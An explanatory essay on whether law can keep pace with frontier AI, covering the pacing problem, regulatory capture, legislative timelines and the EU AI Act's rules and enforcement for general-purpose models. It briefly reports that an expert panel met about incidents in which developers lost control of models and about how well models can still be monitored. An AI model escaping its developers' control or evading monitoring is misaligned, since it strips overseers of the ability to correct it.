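# Can regulation keep pace with frontier AI? How the rules are built to adapt, and how technology firms have shaped or avoided rules

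## What does it mean to rely on regulation to keep pace with AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and court decisions that govern how companies build, sell and use AI systems. The European Union passed a general statute, the AI Act, in 2024. The United States has no federal equivalent, though several states have written their own laws. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are the hardest for these laws to cover because a single model can write software, answer medical questions or help an intruder break into a computer network, and its developer will probably replace it within months.

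Many plans for managing these models lean on regulation without spelling out what that involves. To rely on regulation is to let development go ahead in the expectation that government will contain the dangers in time. For that to work, five things have to happen:

1. Government notices a risk.
2. It passes a rule that covers the risk.
3. It learns what firms are actually doing.
4. It acts when a firm breaches the rule.
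5. The breach costs the firm more than the firm gained from it.

Any of these can fail while the others work. As Tekla Emborg recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt with AI systems for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and negotiators were still arguing over frontier models in the last weeks of 2023. Learning what firms do is also difficult, because officials hear about test results, security lapses and a company's private use of an unreleased model only if the company reports them, an employee talks or an inspector looks.

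Regulators also don't always act on breaches they know about. In The Bridge (2018), Adam Thierer, a critic of heavy technology regulation, quotes a US Food and Drug Administration official who, when asked about hundreds of "rogue" stem-cell clinics, said the agency lacked the "bandwidth to go after all of them at once".

The expected cost of breaking a rule is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a breach earns a firm $100 million and one breach in four leads to a fine, the fine has to exceed $400 million for obeying the rule to be more profitable. This calculation leaves out delay, and a firm that is fined years later may keep the market it won through the breach.

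A chain like this is weaker than its links. Suppose each step worked nine times in ten and the failures were independent of one another. All five would then work together only about 59% of the time. (Real failures are surely not independent. An agency short of staff will be bad at learning and bad at acting.)

### Who relies on regulation, and why

Regulation would help companies that say competition stops them from slowing down alone, because a rule that binds every rival removes the disadvantage of being careful. This argument is sound, but a company can also use it to justify continuing at full speed until there is such a rule.

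Legislators rely on regulation largely because making law is their job. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) disapprovingly cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in a single two-year US Congress. Safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause severe harm, mostly have no say over what a company trains or releases, so law is one of the few ways they can influence those decisions. In March 2023 thousands of people, many of them experts from industry and universities, signed an open letter calling for a temporary international halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Emborg treats the letter as a reason to examine how a legal emergency brake on AI would work in practice.

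### Why law falls behind

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, a difficulty usually called the pacing problem. In the standard statement of the problem, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology is accelerating while the legal system is, if anything, slowing down. He described gridlocked legislatures, slow courts and agencies suffering from "ossification", the build-up of procedures and required analyses that makes each new rule slower to write than the last. As a result, he argued, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

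The US Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in test animals, shows how a rule can become outdated. Scientists soon found that a large share of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, which made the ban unworkable as written. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the clause until 1996. Binding rules can also fail to appear for years, as happened with nanotechnology. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law would be adequate. The United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

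Marchant's remedy is "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that people can write and revise quickly but that courts don't enforce directly. It works best when somebody outside the industry can penalise those who ignore it. For example, leading journals refuse stem-cell papers from researchers who don't follow the field's standards. But when Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance. He also concedes that AI companies will be slow to follow guidelines that cut into their profits. This is a large concession because those guidelines matter most.

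Emborg points out that speeding up oversight or slowing down the technology can close the gap between regulation and AI. She concentrates on speeding up oversight because it is less controversial, and complains that industry lobbyists have encouraged the view that slowing down the technology is impossible.

Regulators also face a deeper problem than speed, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980 and which is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, officials could still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then people have built businesses, habits and political alliances around the technology. Faster lawmaking would not remove the dilemma, because the knowledge lawmakers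 need does not exist in the early years.

The dilemma defeats regulators less often than its starkest form implies, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation. Where a new technology does harm through familiar mechanisms, such as exhaust gases or toxic waste, regulators usually lag and then catch up. For example, countries had millions of dirty cars on the road before they cleaned them up. Failures in nuclear power and civil aviation are hard to predict, but these technologies went well because the danger is concentrated in relatively few facilities with competent operators, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

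The same article lists risks that regulators have handled badly, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which nearly describes general-purpose AI. In regulation's favor, only a handful of companies train frontier models, which makes the field a little like nuclear power, at least until a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. The reassuring record of regulation lagging and then catching up also depends on a condition stated in the article, that nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly during the lag. Much of the disagreement in the field is about whether AI meets that condition.

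Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. His remedies include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite his dilemma but skip these remedies.

### Influence, avoidance and evasion

Technology firms also respond to rules, which the discussion so far has left out. Their responses differ in how the law treats them and in the evidence needed to establish them.

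Lawful influence means trying to change a rule by lobbying, commenting on a draft or asking customers to write to their representatives. Lobbying registers and successive drafts contain evidence of this, but it is hard to show that a draft changed because of the lobbying. Lawful avoidance means arranging a business so that the existing rule does not apply to it. The arrangement is often public, and the dispute is over its purpose. Unlawful evasion means breaking a rule that does apply, usually while hiding the fact. It tends to be discovered through an investigation or a whistleblower, so the known cases must be fewer than the actual ones. Counting all three together as corporate misconduct would be misleading, because most lobbying is legal and some of it improves the rule.

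At its worst, firms' influence becomes regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated firms. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of this idea in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an established firm will often prefer a barrier against competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new entrants to share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Another was that Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

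Stigler's essay never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note, and even an admiring article in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the essay's main fault. Carpenter and Moss (2014) made the most careful correction in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Under their test, an industry's profit from a rule does not by itself prove capture. Anyone who alleges capture has to set out a testable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

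Much of the traditional evidence fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven American case, but they have doubts about that one too. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. Their definition is still the better standard for AI, because the rules are new and evidence of lobbying is much easier to find than evidence of what it achieved.

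Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but left it worth having. If weak capture is more common, as they suspect, some industry influence in an AI law is no reason to give up on the law.

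Regulatory arbitrage is a form of avoidance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) describes it as structuring activity to take advantage of gaps or differences between laws. For example, a corporation might move its legal home across a border to escape a stricter regime.

Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, coined the term for going into a business whose plan depends in large part on getting the law changed. Their main example is Uber, which launched a phone-app taxi service in cities that tightly restricted taxis and then worked to change the restrictions. A carmaker that lobbies against fuel standards is not a regulatory entrepreneur, because its business was already legal and profitable. Regulatory entrepreneurship also differs from regulatory arbitrage, in which a firm takes the law as given. The regulatory entrepreneur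 does not need a formal amendment if officials credibly promise not to enforce the old law.

Such a firm may combine influence, by lobbying, with avoidance, by claiming that an old statute was not written for its new product, and sometimes with evasion, by breaking the law in the meantime. Barry and Pollman remark that a motivated firm can often create a legal grey area, which blurs the line between aggressive interpretation and lawbreaking. They also describe firms that try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators react. These firms exploit the Collingridge dilemma by quickly reaching the stage at which control has become difficult.

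### Who doubts it

Critics doubt regulation for opposite reasons. Those in Stigler's tradition expect the largest companies to end up with rules that suit them. Others, including Thierer, expect the rules to be too strict and to prevent inventions that nobody will know were lost. Thierer writes that many advocates of innovation see the pacing problem as more like a "pacing benefit", and he thinks they are broadly right. He accepts that some technologies are dangerous enough to need oversight, but would provide it mostly through soft law. He also warns that a crackdown will send inventors to more permissive jurisdictions.

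Dickinson expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and he expects premature rules to stifle experiments. Both can be true if compliance is expensive, because a cost that is minor for a large company can bankrupt a start-up. Dickinson would have legislatures do much less and leave AI mainly to general law on fraud, contract, injury and crime, which judges can extend case by case.

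He is right that a country without an AI statute still has other laws, and an ordinary lawsuit may be enough when a chatbot defames somebody. But a lawsuit normally starts after the harm and needs a victim who can identify the cause, so it is poorly suited to damage too large for any company to pay for. Courts are also slow. When the US Department of Justice tried to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s, the case took years, and by Thierer's account rival browsers had made the dispute obsolete before the courts could settle it.

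## How far do laws lag behind AI models?

Recent AI laws in Europe and the United States took between one year and a little over four to go from the first proposal to the first duties on companies that build frontier models. China took under nine months, counting from the release of ChatGPT, which its regulators were reacting to, so the time from an actual draft must have been shorter. The table gives the dates and the number of months, rounded to the nearest whole month.

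| Law | Start of count | Becomes law | First duties for model developers | Months to law | Months to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 39 | 51; 63 to enforcement |
| California, SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 9 | 12 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 9; 13 to final version | 22 |
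| Illinois, SB 315 | 24 January 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; most from 1 January 2028 | 17 | 23; 35 for most |
| China, generative AI measures | 30 November 2022 | May 2023 | 15 August 2023 | about 6 | 9 |

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages over the following four years, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Bans on certain uses came first, in February 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many distinct tasks and go into many products, began that August, and enforcement began a year later. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Tracker*. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the last rules on high-risk systems until August 2028.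 That will be 87 months after the Act was proposed, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) dates to April 2021.

California looks fast partly because the count starts with SB 53, which went from introduction to signature in under nine months, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. But Tech Policy Press' *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* recounts that the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a more sweeping bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California took about 23 months to impose its first duties, much the same as New York and Illinois.

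New York's governor signed the RAISE Act twice. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) announced the first signing, and Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, dates the final version to March 2026. The starting date in the table comes from an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislative tracker Open States lists the Senate's bill as reaching committee on 27 March 2025, and starting from that date would shorten the count by about three weeks.

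The Illinois clock probably starts too early. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the bill under the title "BUSINESS-TECH" and shows no floor amendment until 11 May 2026, so the text filed in January 2025 was probably a placeholder. If so, legislators introduced the real text and passed it in under three weeks. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), eight weeks after the amendment. It surely helped that there was a text to copy, since the law closely tracks those of California and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Most of its duties nevertheless wait until 2028. (Lawyers disagree about some of the dates. Davis Wright Tremaine has the whistleblower rules starting in 2027, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the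 Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) has them starting in 2028.)

Much of the lag therefore comes after a law is passed. There are 63 months between the AI Act's proposal and the enforcement of its duties for general-purpose AI, and 24 of them fall after the Act became law.

### How fast the models change

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calculates this from performance on more than a hundred software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

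The paper noted that the trend may have sped up since 2024, and later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. A dashboard by Dror Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole period and about 129 days (a little over four months) since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's later update, puts it at roughly 3.5 months for the more recent models.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single index of model capability. GPT-4 led this index for about a year. Since February 2024, when another model overtook it, the lead has changed 17 times and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By comparison, the Illinois legislature and governor took eight weeks to enact a law based on a borrowed text.

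In the 24 months between the AI Act's entry into force and its enforcement against GPAI providers, a quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*). That is 64-fold growth if it doubles every four months and about 11-fold if it doubles every seven. Over the full 63 months from proposal to enforcement, even the slower rate gives 512-fold growth.

METR's 64-fold increase between 2024 and 2026 measures progress on software tasks, not how far out of date the Act became. A model that succeeds at a test task may still fail at other jobs of the same length. The size of the increase also depends on the measure. On its own index, Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That is 28 points over the same 24 months, far from a 64-fold increase. Neither measure tracks danger, and a law can keep working as technology improves,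 as a law against fraud does when a fraudster buys a faster computer.

### Which parts of a law go out of date

Laws go out of date when they rely on details that change. The most obvious example is a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The three state laws apply to models above 10^26 operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

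In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), Gregory Dickinson, the critic of early AI statutes discussed above, and Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, treat such thresholds as a clear case of lawmakers getting the details wrong. They argue that rules meant for extreme cases will eventually cover ordinary ones, and that compute may be a poor proxy for harm anyway. They are right that the thresholds will cover more ordinary models over time. But the leading models will still be covered, and the states' heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the number of firms under those duties should grow much more slowly than the number of models above the threshold. If compute is a poor proxy for harm, the more serious error is missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

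It is worse for a law to miss a category altogether, as the 2021 proposal for the AI Act did with general-purpose AI. The proposal presumed that any system outside its listed categories was low risk and placed no obligations on it. As Emborg explains in Verfassungsblog, an annex listed high-risk areas, such as law enforcement, and particular uses within each, such as assessing whether someone will reoffend. A model that can write an essay, a computer program and a legal letter has no single purpose that would place it on such a list.

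The proposal let the Commission update the annex, but only by changing the uses within each area. The European Parliament wanted to let it change the areas as well. Even this would probably not have been enough, because the annex listed uses, while the proposal had left out a kind of model.

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made the omission hard to ignore. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position the following month, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The GPAI duties took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

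The AI Act's slow passage gave the EU time to add rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. If the EU had adopted the 2021 proposal within a year, it would have had to reopen the finished law to add them.

China was quicker, but its first rules also fell short. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for techniques that generate or alter content. Neuillé (2025) says in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* that the chatbot boom made these rules obsolete. That seems too strong, since they required companies to disclose and label synthetic content, which is as sensible now as it was then. But Chinese regulators evidently thought the rules insufficient. They had new measures in force by the following August, and this quick response mattered more than the quality of the first rules.

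General standards, such as the "reasonableness" and "due care" that Dickinson and Frazier recommend, tend to last longer. A developer's duty to take reasonable care does not need amending when models improve, because what counts as reasonable changes with them.

General wording has its own problems, though. Dickinson and Frazier cite the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed", but which courts have struggled to apply to works that people make with AI. A duty of care also gives developers little idea of what to do before the first cases arrive. A compute threshold will need revision, but a company can tell whether its model is above it.

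### The argument over waiting

If early rules are likely to contain mistakes, it may be better to wait. Rinehart (2025) makes this case in *The Value of Waiting* using the concept of a real option from finance, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. The option is valuable because the investor may learn more in the meantime. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, so they should weigh a new rule's immediate benefits against the value of the flexibility they would give up by adopting it.

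Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a rule does 100 units of good if a feared danger is real and 60 units of harm if it isn't, and that the two cases are equally likely. Passing the rule today does 20 units of good on average (half of 100 minus half of 60). Now suppose lawmakers can instead wait a year, find out whether the danger is real, and pass the rule only if it is. If the danger is real, the delay reduces the good from 100 units to 80. Waiting then does 40 units of good on average (half of 80), so lawmakers should wait, even though passing the rule today would be better than never passing it.

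Dickinson and Frazier add that mistakes are likely to do lasting harm because statutes are "sticky". Companies reorganise around a law, and some people's jobs come to depend on complying with it, so even a badly designed law survives. A big state's mistakes can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard before people understood how the flame retardants harmed health. The warning is fair for the AI laws because Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

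The argument for waiting is weakest where harm is irreversible. In the example, waiting and acting at once are equally good if the year's delay does 60 worth of harm. If it does 70, waiting is worth only 15, and lawmakers should act at once. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies, and a death can't be undone. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of the Illinois law, said that such harms had already begun, citing an "AI-inspired" mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility.

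Rinehart replies that the US government already has defences in the more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. He also argues that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them. But officials can't detect much if only developers have the test results. His emphasis on detection is therefore a good argument for making developers report what they find, though it does little to justify restricting what they build.

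Lawmakers who wait may also find it harder to act later. Skladany argues in *Adaptive AI Laws* that problems become harder to stop as more people and businesses get involved, and that a successful technology creates "a new cadre of billionaires ready to capture future regulatory processes". Such lobbying would make the Collingridge dilemma worse. But early rules can also entrench large firms if only they can afford to comply, which is a reason to favour early rules that spare small developers.

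Skladany proposes passing laws now that take effect only when a trigger is reached, such as heavy job losses or a given score on an AI test. This is a reasonable way to act before the evidence is clear, but a threshold based on a test score can become outdated as quickly as one based on compute.

Building a regulator also takes time. The EU set up its AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, in January 2024, about 30 months before enforcement began. The statute fixed the enforcement date, so the gap doesn't prove that the office needed that long, but no agency can hire engineers and learn to judge safety tests in a few weeks. Dickinson and Frazier propose "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the agency can enforce it competently. That is sensible if the legislature also funds the agency. Otherwise, opponents of the law could postpone it indefinitely by underfunding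 the agency.

Dickinson and Frazier also propose "sunset clauses", under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. These clauses weaken the real-options case for waiting, because a temporary rule can keep choices open as well as no rule can. In the example, suppose the rule lapses after a year if the danger proves imaginary, so the loss from a mistake falls from 60 to 10. Acting now is then worth 45, compared with 40 for waiting.

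Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will write laws this way, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. New York did revise the RAISE Act within about three months of the first signing, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. But the provisions they changed had not yet applied to anybody, so neither revision could be based on how those provisions worked in practice.

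## How does the EU AI Act adapt to new models, and is it enforced?

The EU can update much of the AI Act's rulebook for general-purpose AI without amending the Act itself. The Commission can move the line between ordinary models and the riskiest ones, and most of the technical detail is in a code of practice that experts can rewrite in months. Enforcement is at a much earlier stage. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent out many questions, but nobody had reported a fine or a formal proceeding against a model provider.

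The duties come in two tiers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider of a GPAI model must document it, pass information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against intruders. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

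### How a model enters the upper tier

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. This definition adjusts as models improve, without needing amendment, but it is too vague for a company to apply with confidence. The Act therefore presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

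A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can accept or reject the argument.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of an EU law under a power granted in that law. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, and also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Even with some months of preparation, this is far quicker than the 39 months it took to pass the Act. But the Commission can't use this power to create new duties for models above the threshold.

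The Commission can also designate a single model that falls below the threshold. Annex XIII to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, reach and the tools it can use. A model is presumed to have a large effect on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months later. Designation is the Act's main way of dealing with small models that turn out to be dangerous, but it covers only one model at a time and depends on somebody noticing the model.

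A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps identify models that may need the Commission's attention. Most are academics, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, as a member. A simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model, and the alert must include reasons and the relevant facts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it can then demand documents, test the model or designate it. National authorities can also call on the panel, according to the regulation that set it up, published on EUR-Lex.

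The panel first met shortly before enforcement began, so its alerts can have played little part in the first year of the GPAI duties. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves.

### Guidelines and the code of practice

The Commission can issue guidelines on how it interprets the Act without amending it. In July 2025 it published guidelines on which models count as general-purpose AI models. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, but the Commission has said in an official answer that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose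 AI model are broad enough to cover them. This is much better than in 2021, when general-purpose models fell outside the list of regulated uses. Guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and a company can challenge the Commission's interpretation.

The code of practice turns the Act's short, general duties into steps that a company can follow. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and finished about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Revising the code doesn't require a vote in Parliament, but it still takes time, and because signing is voluntary, a revision applies only to companies that accept it.

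*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

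Although Meta refused to sign, it has the same legal duties under the Act as its rivals and must show by some other means that it meets them. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission has told companies that it will trust signatories more, and that others can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in greater detail. That gives companies a reason to sign, as long as the AI Office does treat the two groups differently.

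### From training run to risk report

A hypothetical company has signed the code but has never built a very large model. It plans to train a model with 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model would need 6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^25, operations.

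The training run will cross the threshold a little over halfway through, but the company can calculate this when it books the chips. In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers to estimate training compute before the main run begins, so the two weeks they have to notify the Commission start before the model exists.

Within four weeks of the notification, the company must adopt a safety framework that sets out which tests it will run, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do if a result exceeds the limit. The AI Office receives a full copy. During training, the company runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance.

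Companies that sign the code carry out the full assessment before releasing a model. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company works out how the harm could happen, tests whether the model could contribute to it, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. In most cases, outside evaluators must also test the model. If the risk is above the limit in the framework, the company must either add safeguards and repeat the assessment or withhold the model.

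The company then writes up the results in its first risk report, called a Safety and Security Model Report. It must send this to the AI Office by the day of release, although a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version by then and the full report up to 15 working days later. The company must update the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if the model contributes to a severe disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days if it seriously harms someone's health.

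The company never needs the AI Office's approval for the model and can release it on the day the office receives the report, before any official has read it. Under a licensing system like the one for new medicines, officials would read the evidence first. The EU's approach avoids delaying releases, but officials will discover a poor assessment only once people are already using the model. The lead among frontier models changes hands about every seven weeks, so the company may well be training a successor by the time officials finish reading the report.

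### Does the compute threshold work?

The main advantage of the compute threshold is that a company can calculate training compute before training a model, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Test scores are available only after training, and companies can argue about which tests matter.

But developers can train a capable model with less compute than that. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the same rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 with comparatively little further training, so neither model would have triggered the presumption. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

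Developers can get more capability from the same training compute by improving the training method, choosing better data, or training a small model on a large one's answers. They can also let a finished model work longer on each question, which uses a lot of compute that doesn't count as training. As a hypothetical example, if the training compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10^24 in 2029, well under the Act's threshold of 10^25.

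The threshold will also cover a growing number of unremarkable models. Analysts considering American laws forecast more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030. The number covered in Europe would be at least that high, since all of those models also exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Unlike the American states' heaviest duties, the EU's duties for systemic-risk models have no minimum revenue, so they can apply to quite small companies. The AI Office will have to deal with all of them.

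Raising the compute threshold would cover fewer models but miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would do the opposite. No single number can fix both problems, so the Act also lets the Commission designate models individually.

There is a case for keeping the threshold at 10^25 even as it comes to cover ordinary models. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus will be just as dangerous in three years, when dozens of better models exist. By then, however, it may no longer match "the most advanced" models and could drop out of the Act's definition. A fixed threshold would keep it under supervision. The drawback is extra paperwork for many harmless models, which the code could reduce by requiring less of providers whose models are clearly weaker than others already on the market.

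### The enforcement ladder

The Commission's powers over GPAI providers rise in severity from a request for documents to a fine.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | At any time, to check compliance |
| 92 | Test the model itself or through outside experts, with access that can include source code | The information is insufficient, or the scientific panel raises an alert |
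| 93 | Require compliance or new safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | There is a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke its duties intentionally or through negligence |

The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with a provider before testing its model or demanding changes. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. He thinks early use of the procedure could bring results without years of litigation, but warns that if the Commission settles for vague assurances, companies will learn that these are enough.

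Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model. That appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 puts both failures under the 3% ceiling. The 1% figure comes from Article 99, which deals with misleading answers to national authorities. A 1% ceiling would make it much cheaper for a company with something to hide to refuse an answer.

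For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, or 3%. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum, it can still expect to profit from a breach worth more than €75 million to it. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is a fixed €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be less than that. A young laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any sales could therefore face a fine smaller than the cost of one large training run. An order to withdraw the model would hurt either company far more, because it would end the model's European sales.

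Maximum fines are also lower than under the EU's other digital laws. Christoph puts them at 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and 6% under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms. But he notes an advantage over the privacy law, which is that the Commission fines GPAI providers itself instead of depending on 27 national authorities, some of them short of staff.

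### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

By August, the AI Office had been holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers for a year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice". It adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue fails.

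Even so, the AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers took effect, when it sent out documents titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. He takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

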